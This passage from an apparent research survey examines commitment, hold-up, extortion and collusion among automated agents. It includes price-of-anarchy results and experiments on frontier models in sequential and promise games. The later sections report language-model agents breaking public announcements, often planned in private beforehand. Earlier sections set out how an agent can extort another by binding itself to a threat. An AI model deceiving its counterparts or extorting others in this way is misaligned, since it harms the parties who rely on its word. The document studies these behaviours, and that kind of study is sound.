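| Both at once | 5 or less | No |
| Seller first | 6 | No |
| Buyer first | 2 | Yes |

The total of 2 comes from Geffner's general formula for games with two actions. The buyer gets the 2 it could secure by ignoring all advice, and the seller gets 0. Letting the seller commit first prevents this, but in other games it can rule out the most efficient plan. In one such game, that plan has a total of 3, but neither simultaneous nor sender-first commitments can achieve more than 2.5. A designer who sets the order may therefore have to choose between a guaranteed minimum and a chance at the best result.

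### Threats and unequal division

In the hold-up game, whichever side commits first can take 13 of the 14 available. Geffner finds a similar advantage for a sender that commits first. It can get the total payoff from the best single action, minus what the receiver could get by ignoring its advice. In both cases, the second agent accepts very little because the first has made sure that refusing would be no better.

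Such a division can still leave both sides better off than they would have been apart, but extortion leaves the victim worse off. Suppose agent A can delete agent B's files, in which case A would lose 1 and B would lose 10. Without commitments, B can ignore the threat, because A would lose by carrying it out. But if A can bind itself to delete the files unless B pays 9, B is better off paying. A then gains 9, and B loses 9 and gets nothing in return.

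Before A makes its threat, B can prevent this by visibly binding itself never to pay. A would then lose 1 by carrying out the threat, so it has no reason to make it. But if both bind themselves without seeing the other's commitment, A deletes the files, and the payoffs are −1 for A and −10 for B. Extortion therefore creates the same kind of race as Chicken, in which even the victim has a reason to commit early.

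The commitment folk theorem offers B little protection. A can hold B's payoff down to −10, so an outcome in which B loses 9 still counts as individually rational.

A platform could refuse to enforce any commitment that the affected agents haven't accepted. B would never accept A's threat, but it would accept an offer of useful work. This rule would not stop an agent that can bind itself without the platform, for example by locking instructions into a successor.

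Reputation can help too, as Kokotajlo acknowledges for ordinary situations with low stakes. Paying saves B only 1, so B does better to refuse if paying would invite another demand for 9 with probability above 1/9 and refusing would not. But A could respond by asking for less. Reputation also does little for a victim whose possible loss is much larger than any it expects to face later.

### Harm to outsiders

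Two agents may also make commitments that benefit them at the expense of people who had no say. Pricing software provides the most evidence, because sellers have used it for years. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped set the prices of about a third of the top 1,600 products on Amazon.

The economists Brown and MacKay (2023) studied sellers whose software updates prices at different speeds. As a simple example, suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 84 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If they set prices simultaneously, each charges 28 and earns 1,568.

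Now suppose A changes its price once a week and B's software responds within the hour. B's best response is 21 plus a quarter of A's price. A knows that B will quickly match part of any price change, so A raises its price to 30 and B charges 28.5. A earns 1,575 and B about 1,625. Both sellers gain and their customers pay more, although the sellers never made an agreement.

Installing the software works as a commitment here because A can count on B's response. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) describes work by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2025) that explicitly treats the choice of a pricing algorithm as a leader's commitment. The leader uses a "no-regret" algorithm, which does about as well in the long run as any single fixed price would have. If the follower then roughly maximises its own profit, prices end up above the competitive level.

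Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that learning algorithms can set prices above the one-shot equilibrium without being told to collude. Related studies reviewed in *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) found that algorithms can learn to keep prices high by punishing price cuts. This is closer to cooperation in a repeated game than to a binding commitment, because a seller can switch its algorithm off.

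Algorithms may not need punishment to keep prices high. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that, with some probability, algorithms can get stuck at high prices permanently, even if they never communicate. Tests that look for punishment can miss this. The algorithm's design also matters. In earlier work, algorithms reached near-monopoly prices when they learned only from the prices they had tried, but competitive prices when they also estimated what other prices would have earned.

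*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also cites field evidence that German petrol stations in local markets with two firms earned higher margins once both used pricing software, but not when only one did. It reports that Brown and MacKay found higher prices for all sellers when only some adopted faster pricing, and that another researcher found patterns consistent with tacit collusion on Amazon.

These findings are good evidence that pricing software can raise prices, but weaker evidence that commitment is the reason. If one fast seller were always enough to raise prices, German margins should have risen when a single station adopted the software. The German result fits better with two programs learning to respond to each other. Most of the research also concerns markets with two sellers, and both theory and laboratory experiments indicate that collusion is harder with more sellers. Pricing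 software can also benefit customers, for instance by responding quickly to changes in the market.

Existing law permits much of this conduct. Sellers who agree on prices and write software to carry out the agreement can face prosecution, as poster sellers on Amazon did in the United States. But *Learning to Charge More* notes that high prices are generally lawful if the algorithms reached them without communicating. A marketplace could remove the advantage of faster responses by letting all sellers change their prices only at the same set times, much as a batch auction does for traders. In the example above, both prices would return to 28. But algorithms might still learn to punish price cuts.

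### Safe Pareto improvements

Commitment may be worth having despite its dangers, because principals could also use it to make conflict between their agents less damaging. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for changes to agents' instructions that leave no principal worse off, however the agents would have played the original game.

In one thought experiment, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each has an expert commission decide whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both would normally raise an army. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

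The countries don't know what their commissions would do, so they can't easily agree on a compromise that both prefer. But they can instruct the commissions not to raise armies and to treat two unarmed demands as if they were as bad as war:

| Who demands the desert | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions act on without armies | Countries' real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
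| Only the first | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same demands. If the countries would have gone to war, each now gets 1 instead of −5, and every other outcome is unchanged. Neither country has to predict what would have happened or give up any bargaining power.

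Each instruction must take effect only if the other country gives the same one. Otherwise, a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour. Either programs that read each other's instructions or a contract that both sides sign could enforce this condition.

In some cases only one principal has to restrict its agent. In the journal version of the paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource. The second robot controls access tightly because the first has a reason to steal. If the first robot's owner commits it not to steal, the second no longer needs the controls, which slow both robots down. The owners can benefit from this even if the robots still disagree about which of two projects to work on.

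Payments make such improvements possible in more games. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version of Chicken in which a crash gives each player −9. If only one player swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 3. The second player can also concede completely, which gives the first player 8 and itself 0, but it never would because swerving is always better for it.

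If each player expects to get 5, no compromise can satisfy both, because they would need a total of 10 and no outcome has a total above 8. They can still agree to play a symbolic version of the game and turn its result into real moves and payments. Each original payoff v becomes v/2 + 2.5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 stays at 5. For example, if the first player wins the symbolic game, the second concedes and the first pays it 3, which gives them 5 and 3. Neither player does worse in any outcome, so both can accept the change whatever they expect to happen. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made these improvements substantially more common and larger.

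The guarantee depends on assumptions about the agents. They must play two games with the same structure the same way, even if the moves have different names. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that labels and context can influence which equilibrium people choose. Removing a move that is always worse than another must also not change how the agents play. This assumption can fail if the agents can make further commitments or play repeatedly, which limits what the method can do about commitment races. The agents must also follow their instructions without pursuing goals of their own.

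A principal may also be more willing to risk conflict if conflict has become less harmful. If both countries know that two demands will no longer lead to war, each has a reason to choose a more aggressive commission. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore argues that agents will accept these arrangements only if taking part doesn't lead the other side to demand more. Its research agenda leaves the exact condition as an open question. Agents might also prefer different safe improvements, which would give them a new source of conflict.

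DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé address some of these problems in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Each agent submits a program that makes its usual demands, but if the demands clash, the programs switch to a better outcome that both propose. The Center reports that, under certain assumptions about what agents expect from others that refuse to take part, each agent prefers to take part and ends up no worse off than if it had fully given in to the other's demands. The agents must also be able to check how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances.

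In a related idea, B could give its agent a "surrogate goal", such as caring slightly more about a worthless test file than about the real files, to limit the damage from extortion. If deleting the test file is no worse for A than deleting the real ones, A will threaten the test file instead. B's agent would still give in as often as before, so A has no reason to object. If the agent refused and A deleted the test file, B would lose nothing of value, but A would still collect 9 whenever the threat succeeded.

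Safe Pareto improvements also protect only the parties to the game. If two sellers' agents would sometimes start a price war, replacing it with a milder outcome could be safe for both sellers but deprive their customers of the low prices.

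## How much value sequential play loses

Commitment devices carry dangers, so the case for them depends on how much agents lose without them. In the hold-up game, step-by-step choice cuts total surplus from 14 to 10. A sceptic can reply that economists study hold-up because it leads to bad outcomes, and that most sequential dealings may turn out well.

Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos, in *The Curse of Simultaneity* (2012), proposed measuring the loss by the sequential price of anarchy, which is the best possible total surplus divided by the total surplus in the worst subgame-perfect equilibrium. A ratio of 1 means nothing is lost. For a class of games, the sequential price of anarchy is the highest ratio that any game in the class can produce, with the players moving in any order. If the players have costs instead of gains, the ratio is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the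 lowest possible total cost.

In the hold-up game the ratio is 14/10, or 1.4. If the plain unit were worth only 2 to the buyer, the ratio would be 7, because the pair would end up with 2 instead of 14. A single example is therefore weak evidence of how much agents lose in general.

### Picking from a shared pool

*The Quality of Equilibria for Set Packing Games* (de Jong and Uetz, 2017) studies agents that take items from a shared pool, such as service providers that pick jobs from an internet portal. Each job can go to only one agent, and each agent can handle only certain combinations of jobs.

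Suppose two jobs are worth 1 each. Agent A can do either job but not both, and agent B can do only job 2. If A picks first, it has no reason to prefer either job. In the worst equilibrium it takes job 2, which leaves B with nothing. The total is then 1 instead of 2, so the ratio is 2. If B picks first, both jobs get done.

The loss occurs even without the tie. If job 2 is worth 1.01, A strictly prefers it, and the total is 1.01 instead of 2.01. But this outcome is Pareto-efficient, because A would lose 0.01 by switching to job 1. A high ratio therefore doesn't show that another outcome would be better for every agent.

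If B paid A 0.5 to leave job 2 alone, both would gain. But A has to pick first, and B's promise to pay afterwards would not be credible. So if agents can pay each other, a loss of total surplus can be a commitment problem even when the outcome without payments is Pareto-efficient.

De Jong and Uetz prove that the ratio is never above 2 in these games. Each job in the best allocation is either taken by some agent in an equilibrium or left untaken. The taken jobs are together worth no more than the equilibrium total. The untaken jobs are also worth no more than that total, because each agent could have taken the ones the best allocation gives it instead of what it picked, so its pick must be worth at least as much. The best total is therefore at most twice the equilibrium total.

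The limit falls to about 1.58 if all agents can handle the same combinations. It rises to 3 if agents can't always find their best combination but always get at least half of its value.

*Equilibrium Analysis of Customer Attraction Games* (Deng, Gan and colleagues, 2023) finds similar ratios for content providers that choose topics in turn. Suppose 400 people are interested in cooking and 199 others in chess. The first provider chooses cooking. The second also chooses cooking, because half of that audience is 200 people and chess would bring only 199. Together they attract 400 people instead of 599, a ratio just under 3/2, which is the limit for two providers. With many providers, the ratio can get close to 2 or possibly higher.

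### Auctions held one after another

Agents can lose much more when a move changes how others will act later. In *Limits of Efficiency in Sequential Auctions*, Feldman, Lucier and Syrgkanis (2013) give an example in which an auctioneer sells two identical items, one after the other, to two buyers. The highest bidder for each item pays its own bid. Buyer A values each item at 9, while buyer B wants only one and values it at 5.

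If A wins the first item, B competes for the second, so A has to pay 5 for each and makes a profit of 8. If A lets B win the first item, B has no use for another, so A gets the second for almost nothing and makes a profit of 9. A therefore lets B have an item that A values more than B does, which reduces total surplus, including what the seller receives, from 18 to 14.

How bad this can get depends on what the bidders want, as Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2011) show in *Sequential Auctions and Externalities*:

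| What bidders want | Worst outcome in sequential first-price auctions |
|---|---|
| Each item has the same value to a bidder whatever else it wins (additive) | No loss |
| Each bidder wants only one item (unit-demand) | At least half of the best total, if bidders don't randomise |
| Each extra item adds less value the more a bidder already has (submodular) | No limit on the loss |

With additive values, winning one item doesn't change what a bidder will pay for the next, so nobody gains by letting a rival win.

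With unit-demand bidders, each bidder could have won the item it gets in the best allocation by bidding slightly more than that item's price. What it actually won must therefore be worth at least the value of that item minus its price. If we add this up over all bidders, the best total value is at most the equilibrium total plus the sum of the prices. The prices can't add up to more than the equilibrium total, because bidders don't pay more than their items are worth to them. The equilibrium total is therefore at least half the best total. If bidders randomise, the proven guarantee drops to a quarter.

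With submodular values, bidders may give up many items to protect a small profit later. In one example, two bidders each value every early item at about 1, so competing with each other for these items would leave them almost no profit. Each also hopes to buy a different late item worth about 2. If either wins even one early item, a rival will compete for both late items and eliminate both bidders' profits. So they let the early items go to bidders that have hardly any use for them. With 80 early items, total surplus is about 8 instead of 88.

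Feldman and colleagues find that the loss can also grow in proportion to the number of items and bidders when some bidders are additive and the rest are unit-demand. Losses this large don't occur when all the bidders are of the same kind. If the auctioneer sold all the items at the same time, any equilibrium in which bidders don't randomise would be efficient, although such an equilibrium doesn't always exist.

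These ratios describe the worst case, not the average, and none of these results shows how often real auctions lose value. The largest loss that Paes Leme and colleagues demonstrate for unit-demand bidders is a third, not a half. The example with 80 early items needs finely balanced values and a particular order of sale. Feldman and colleagues leave open whether a seller could avoid such losses by choosing a better order.

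The results suggest that sequential play can lose the most value when an early mover's payoff depends heavily on how later movers respond. In the job-picking game, later agents cannot reduce what an earlier agent has already secured. In the hold-up game, the seller invests and the buyer decides how much of that investment the seller gets back.

### When taking turns helps

Moving in turn can also prevent mistakes that agents make when they move at the same time. Suppose two jobs need to run on two computers, and a different computer suits each job. Each job takes 1 minute on the computer that suits it and 100 minutes on the other. Each job's owner wants to minimize the total running time on the computer its job uses. If both owners choose at once, each may pick the wrong computer. Neither gains by switching alone, because the total running time it faces would rise from 100 to 101 minutes.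 If they choose in turn, both pick the right computer.

*The Curse of Simultaneity* shows that the loss in such scheduling games can be arbitrarily large when agents choose at the same time, but is limited when they choose in turn and there are no ties. The limit is weak, however, because it doubles with every extra job.

Taking turns helps more when agents share costs. Suppose ten agents each need a server. Each can rent its own for $1 or join a shared server that costs $1.10 in total, split equally among its users. If they all choose at the same time, everyone renting privately is an equilibrium, because an agent that switched alone would pay $1.10. The total cost is then $10.

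Taking turns helps here only if the agents look ahead. If they do, the first agent joins the shared server because it knows the others will follow. Each then pays 11 cents, and the total is $1.10. Greedy agents would still spend $10 in total, because each would choose its own server for $1 over a shared one that costs $1.10 if nobody else has joined.

In games of this kind with ten agents and no ties, the cost is at most about 2.9 times the lowest possible when agents choose in sequence, compared with 10 times when they choose at the same time. But *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing* (Correa, de Jong and colleagues, 2019) reports a later finding by Bilò and colleagues that ties undo most of this improvement.

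Taking turns can even make outcomes worse. In a congestion game, agents choose among shared resources, such as roads or data links, that get slower as more agents use them. The table gives the worst ratios when each resource's delay rises in a straight line with the number of users. *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* (van den Bosse, Uetz and Walter, 2022) gives the figures for two to four agents, and Correa and colleagues proved the result for many agents moving in turn.

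| Number of agents | Moving in turn | Moving at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.13 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 2.5 |
| Many | No limit | 2.5 |

Moving in turn is better than moving simultaneously for two or three agents and worse for four. For large numbers of agents, Correa and colleagues construct a plan that is bad for the group, and they add punishments for any agent that departs from it. The punishments are credible because the punishing agents lose nothing by carrying them out.

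*The Curse of Ties in Congestion Games with Limited Lookahead* (Groenland and Schäfer, 2018) gives a small example of how this can happen. Two travellers are going to the same place, and Red chooses before Blue. The metro takes 6 minutes. The only bike takes 3 minutes with one rider or 5 with two, followed by a walk of 1 minute by the short route or 2 by the long one. Red would like to cycle and then walk the short route, because the whole trip takes 4 minutes if Blue goes by metro.

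Once Red has chosen the bike, Blue needs 6 minutes whether it takes the metro or shares the bike and walks the short route. Suppose Blue shares the bike if Red chooses the short route, but takes the metro if Red chooses the long one. Red then needs 6 minutes in total by the short route and 5 by the long one. So Red walks the long route, although this helps nobody.

If the metro were one second faster, Blue would always take it and Red could use the short route. Groenland and Schäfer's results suggest that the unlimited losses in larger networks also depend on ties. Correa and colleagues concede that their construction may look unrealistic. Exact ties may be rare when agents compare finely measured costs, but they are more likely with whole-number prices or identical offers.

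### Looking further ahead

Agents may look only part of the way ahead, and a full solution can be too hard to compute. In congestion games, finding one is NP-hard even with two agents. Groenland and Schäfer therefore study agents that plan for their own move and a fixed number of moves after it, as if the game ended there.

An agent that plans only for its own move is greedy, while one that plans to the end uses full backward induction. Planning one more step ahead doesn't always bring the group closer to the best outcome.

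Suppose five agents choose between two data services in turn. Service R costs $5, split equally among its users. Service S costs $6 for a single user, or $2 each for two or more. The best outcome is for all five to use R and pay $1 each.

| How many moves each agent plans for | What all five choose | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | R | $5 |
| 2 | S | $10 |
| 3 or more | R | $5 |

A greedy first agent picks R because it costs $5 instead of $6, and the others join because sharing makes R cheaper. An agent that plans for two moves calculates that two users would pay $2.50 each for R but only $2 each for S, so it picks S and the others follow. An agent that plans for three moves picks R because three users would pay only $1.67 each. Planning for two moves instead of one doubles the total cost, and planning for three brings it back down.

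In the ten-server example, by contrast, planning for two moves is enough. The first agent sees that if the next agent joins it, each will pay 55 cents instead of $1.

Groenland and Schäfer identify some cases in which looking further ahead does no harm. If all agents have the same options, costs fall as more agents share an option, and there are no ties, agents that look all the way ahead always reach the best outcome. If each option's cost is also a fixed fee split among its users plus a flat charge per user, looking more moves ahead never raises the total cost. In certain simple road networks without ties, foresight doesn't change the worst-case total cost, although looking all the way ahead guarantees the first agent the lowest cost.

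Foresight can also cause a loss. In Feldman and colleagues' auction, if buyer A were greedy, it would outbid B for both items, and total surplus would be 18. A lets B win an item only because A thinks about the next auction. Making agents plan better can therefore stop them from choosing greedily and still leave the group worse off.

### Large random games

Worst cases don't show what happens in a typical game, and a typical game is hard to define. One approach, used in *Random Extensive Form Games and its Application to Bargaining* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2018), is to generate games at random. Two players move through a tree with two options at every branching point. Each end point has a pair of payoffs drawn at random, independently of the other pairs. The players choose by backward induction.

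If the players alternate, the outcome converges to a single Pareto-efficient point as the tree gets deeper. If a coin flip decides who moves at each branching point, the outcome doesn't converge to a single point, but the probability that it is very close to some Pareto-efficient outcome still approaches 1.

This happens because whoever moves picks the better of two outcomes for itself. If an outcome is good for one player and bad for the other, the player it favors will tend to pick it and the other will tend to reject it. Either player will tend to pick an outcome that is good for both, and a deep tree gives them many chances to do so.

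The proof for alternating players is by contradiction. If the outcome settled at a point that both players could improve on, the probability of an outcome better for both would grow by at least 24% with every extra level of the tree. It would eventually exceed 1, which is impossible.

In a deep enough tree with unrelated payoffs, backward induction rarely leads to an outcome that everyone would like to change. These results are evidence against the claim that it normally does. Pareto-efficient outcomes can still be unequal. When two players divide a fixed amount in a random alternating game, the player with the last move gets about 62% of it. If there are three options at each point and coin flips decide who moves, the outcome tends towards one player's favourite or the other's, with equal probability.

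The results also cover only two players and guarantee nothing for short trees. More seriously, the payoffs in real deals aren't independent of each other. In the hold-up game, for every price that would repay the seller's investment, there is a lower one that the buyer prefers and the seller would still accept. More moves don't help if the payoffs keep following a pattern like this. In the centipede game, for example, the first player stops at once however long the game is.

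The hold-up game is therefore a good guide to deals with the same structure, but not to sequential games in general. When principals assess a deal between their agents, the number of moves matters less than whether one agent must spend money before another decides how much the first gets back.

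## How AI agents choose in sequential games, and whether they keep promises

Backward induction predicts hold-up when agents care only about their own payoff and reason to the end of the game. AI agents might be more generous or worse at looking ahead, and these two possibilities would call for different remedies. People are a useful comparison because they often don't behave as the theory predicts.

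### How people play

In the centipede game, a first player who reasons by backward induction stops immediately. In experiments, people usually pass several times before someone stops, but they rarely continue to the end.

Passing can make sense even for a selfish player. Suppose Alice has a pile of 4 coins and a pile of 1. She can take the larger pile and leave Bob the smaller, or pass both to Bob, which doubles each pile. If Bob then takes the 8, Alice gets 2 instead of the 4 she could have taken. If he passes back, the piles double again and she can take 16. Passing therefore earns her more on average if Bob has more than a one in seven chance of passing back.

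The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey found in 1992 that they could explain the results of their experiment by assuming that about 5% of players were altruists. Selfish players may then pass early on because the other player might be an altruist.

Skill at looking ahead doesn't by itself determine when a player stops. In a 2009 study by Palacios-Huerta and Volij, every chess grandmaster stopped at the first chance. When Levitt, List and Sadoff tried to replicate this result a year later, none of their 16 grandmasters stopped at that point.

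People also invest without protection in the hold-up game. In Hoppe and Schmitz's experiment, sellers invested in 41.5% of pairs without a contract and in 67.2% of pairs with an option contract that the buyer could renegotiate, although in theory such an option makes no difference. Concern for the other side's payoff doesn't explain the increase, because the buyer is free to set the price with or without the option. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that both sides used the contract price as a benchmark for what they were entitled to.

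### Two frontier models in the hold-up game

In October 2026, Yao and colleagues had two recent models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, play the same game. The researchers gave each agent the full rules, named its principal and told it to maximise that principal's profit. The agents saw each other's moves but couldn't exchange messages.

There were 96 business scenarios, half with the usual numbers and half with numbers three times as large. Three pairings of models played every scenario under five sets of rules, which makes 1,440 games. The contract price was 15 with the usual numbers and 45 with the larger ones. The table states the rules with a price of 15, but the AI rates cover both sets of numbers:

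| Rules | After the seller adapts the unit or doesn't | Human pairs in which the seller adapted | AI pairs in which the seller adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | The buyer names a price | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | The same, but the rules mention 15 as a common, non-binding price | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | The sale takes place at 15 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Renegotiable option | The buyer can pay 15 or name its own price | 67.2% | 0% |
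| Binding option | The buyer can pay 15 or leave without the unit | 90.9% | 100% |

Sellers adapted the unit in all 288 games with the binding option and in none of the 864 games with no contract, a reference price or a renegotiable option. One seller facing the renegotiable option explained, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt." Every buyer refused to sign the fixed-price contract because it expected to pay 15 for a plain unit worth 10.

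The binding option is the most useful for telling greedy choice from step-by-step choice. A greedy seller would refuse to adapt the unit even with this protection, but these sellers always adapted it, so they refused in the other games because they were looking ahead.

The sellers never adapted a unit without protection, so these games couldn't show how buyers would have treated a seller who did. Yao and colleagues therefore told separate buyer agents that the seller had already adapted the unit. None of these buyers used the renegotiable option, and every one offered 0 or 1 for a unit worth 22, or 66 with the larger numbers, so the sellers had been right to expect almost nothing.

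The instruction to maximise profit doesn't seem to explain how the agents played. In another 1,152 games, half the agents had no such instruction, and the rates stayed at 100% with the binding option and 0% with no contract or the renegotiable one. But even these agents acted as a named company's sales or procurement agent. The result doesn't show what an agent would do if its principal asked it to be fair, and Huang and colleagues found that instructions to maximise the group's payoff change behaviour a great deal.

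Another possible explanation is that the agents remember the answer, since hold-up and option contracts are standard textbook material. Yao and colleagues tested this by changing the numbers so that the usual answer was wrong. In one scenario, the option price was 10 and the plain unit was already worth 14 to the buyer, so the buyer would use the option either way and adapting would only cost the seller money. A seller that adapts whenever the price covers its cost would still adapt here, but none of the 48 sellers in games of this kind did. In 96 comparison games where adapting was profitable, every seller adapted.

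A second change tested whether sellers would make the opposite mistake and adapt at a loss. With an option price of 21 and an adaptation cost of 30, adapting wins the sale but loses the seller 9. GPT-6.1 Sol sellers refused to sign any such contract, so only nine games reached the decision whether to adapt. All nine had a Claude Opus 5.5 seller, which never adapted. This is much less evidence than the first change provided.

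### What happens when the investor names the price

In theory, an agent that can name the final price has no reason to fear hold-up. Yao and colleagues tested this with a buyer that invests before it deals with a simple pricing program. For example, a film studio can spend 0, 15, 30 or 45 on permanent fittings for a motion-capture service, which makes the service worth 80, 145, 167.5 or 172.5 to the studio, respectively.

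If the studio's agent names the price, the program accepts any price of at least 0.5. The agent does best by spending 30, which leaves it with 167.5 − 0.5 − 30 = 137. If the program names the price, it leaves the agent only 0.5 of the value, so the agent should spend nothing.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the best investment in all 768 decisions, but two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, did not. When they named the price, Luna lost an average of 88.9 out of an attainable 137.0 and Haiku lost 31.8, mostly by offering the program far more than it would have accepted. Telling the models exactly how the program would respond cut their losses to 37.2 and 5.1, so a large part of their difficulty was predicting the program's last move.

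The main results are unusually clear, but they come from a preprint that studied a narrow setting. The prompts listed every payoff and stated that the agents would never meet again. Every game between two agents included GPT-6.1 Sol, so Claude Opus 5.5 never played a copy of itself. The human figures come from a different laboratory with different incentives and procedures.

The contract choice was also artificial. An option at 15 gives the buyer 7, less than the about 10 it would get by bargaining without a contract, but the buyer signed because refusing would have left it with 0. The experiment therefore shows that a binding option protects a seller once both sides have signed it, but not that a buyer would choose this option over bargaining without a contract.

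### When the game hides something

Other experiments found language models much further from best responses. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) on games with hidden information. In the simplest game, a model repeatedly chooses A or B against an opponent that plays A with a fixed probability. The model knows the payoffs and sees every past move, but must estimate that probability.

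Once an agent has estimated how often its opponent will play each action, choosing its own action is easy. Suppose A yields 6 if the opponent also plays A and 0 otherwise, while B always yields 4. If the opponent plays A half the time, A yields 3 on average, so B is better.

Sobotka and colleagues trained a probe, a simple statistical tool, to extract each model's estimate of its opponent from the network's internal activity. The best response to that estimate would have earned a higher payoff than the model's actual play in about 95% of games.

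That percentage alone could mislead, because the comparison used each model's probabilities of choosing A and B, so a model that chose the better move 90% of the time would still count as falling short. But the gap was also large. Llama's play achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over choosing at random, and a best response to its own decoded estimate would have achieved nearly all the rest. Counting only each model's most likely move didn't change the conclusion.

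Part of the problem was a bias towards the letter A. A model often gave the best move a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but a much lower one when it was labelled B. Listing B first made no difference. Stating the estimate in the prompt reduced the bias but didn't consistently raise payoffs across the games.

The models also got worse at using new evidence as a game went on. By round 10, the match between their internal updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial level. This matters for reputation because an agent that reacts weakly to recent evidence may be slow to stop trusting a partner that has started cheating.

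These results don't contradict the hold-up experiment, because the experiments differ in at least three ways. The hold-up prompt gave the agents everything they needed to solve the game, while the open models had to infer a hidden strategy. The hold-up agents could reason and had to give a reason for each decision, while the open models had to answer with a single letter. The hold-up models were also newer and more capable.

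There is some evidence on each difference. Sobotka and colleagues report that for GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap largely closes with two possible moves and reopens with three. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b in a small maze with no opponent and nothing hidden. The model sometimes reported correctly that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it, so hidden information can't be the whole explanation. Reasoning before acting seems to help, since the paper's measure of the value lost by not acting on available information fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards.

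The maze measure is rough because it relies on values that Okcu and colleagues inferred from the model's moves. Those values predicted only 45% of new moves, even after the model reasoned.

Real procurement probably falls between the two kinds of task. A supplier's agent may know its own costs exactly but have to guess the buyer's budget from earlier offers. It could then refuse a safe investment because it misjudged the buyer, and a binding contract would not correct that mistake.

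### Promises before a single move

The rules did not let the hold-up agents make promises. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested how nine earlier models act after an announcement, using six standard games with groups of three to five players. In each test, the prompt stated what the model and the other players had publicly announced, and the model then chose its real move in private. Nothing enforced the announcements.

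On average across models and games, the models broke 56.6% of these promises. Rates ranged from 29.4% for the small model Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Group size made little difference.

The average depends heavily on which promises the models had to keep. In the public goods game, three players each have five tokens and choose how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by half and the players split it equally, so a player gets back only half of each token they contribute. An agent that cares only about its own payoff contributes nothing, so it would break five of the six possible announcements (all except "0 tokens"), or 83%. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini both broke 83%, while Qwen3-30B broke none.

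Across all six games, GPT-5-mini seems to ignore its own announcement and choose a best response to the other players' announcements. An agent that did this would break about half its promises in the three games with two options and about 83% in the other three. That averages 67%, which is GPT-5-mini's overall rate.

Shi and colleagues also sorted the broken promises by who would benefit if everyone else kept theirs. The rates count only the cases where a model had an opportunity of that kind:

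| Type of broken promise | Effect on the agent's payoff | Effect on the group | How often models used the opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Higher | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No higher | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No higher | No better | 19.3% |

Models were generally more willing to break a promise when doing so didn't hurt the group. But in the public goods game, and in a game where diners split a bill equally, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini broke essentially every promise they could profit from breaking, even though each breach hurt the group.

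The "win-win" label can also make the agents' behavior look better than it is. In one game, three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they take more than nine fish in total. If each announces a catch of two, any one of them can take five instead without collapsing the lake, because the total is exactly nine. The study counts this as win-win. But if all three take five, the total is 15, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing.

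Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most models, the majority of this reasoning showed little or no awareness that a promise was being broken. But the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a model's failure to mention the breach is weak evidence that it hadn't considered it.

The design may also have made breaking a promise easier, because the models didn't choose their announcements and were instructed to maximise their own payout. An agent might treat a promise differently if it had made it in order to close a deal.

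### Promises over ten rounds

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agents made their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after seeing the earlier ones, and then chose its move. Afterwards, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted one another.

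Among copies of the same model, the rate of broken announcements varied widely by game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the bill-splitting game but 15.3% in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in the effort game and 61.9% in a game where someone must volunteer to bear a cost for the group. Llama-4-Maverick ranged from 10.2% to 98.6% across games.

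In the games with the most broken promises, over 90% of the breaches were already in the agents' private plans. Awareness was low in the one-shot study, and the planning prompt may explain the difference. It asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

Agents that broke a promise did not always act selfishly. In the bill-splitting game, a cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2, while an expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8. With five diners, switching to the expensive dish adds only 1.2 to a diner's share of the bill, so the diner comes out 3.8 ahead. If everyone orders the expensive dish, each ends up with 2, instead of the 3 they would get if everyone ordered the cheap one.

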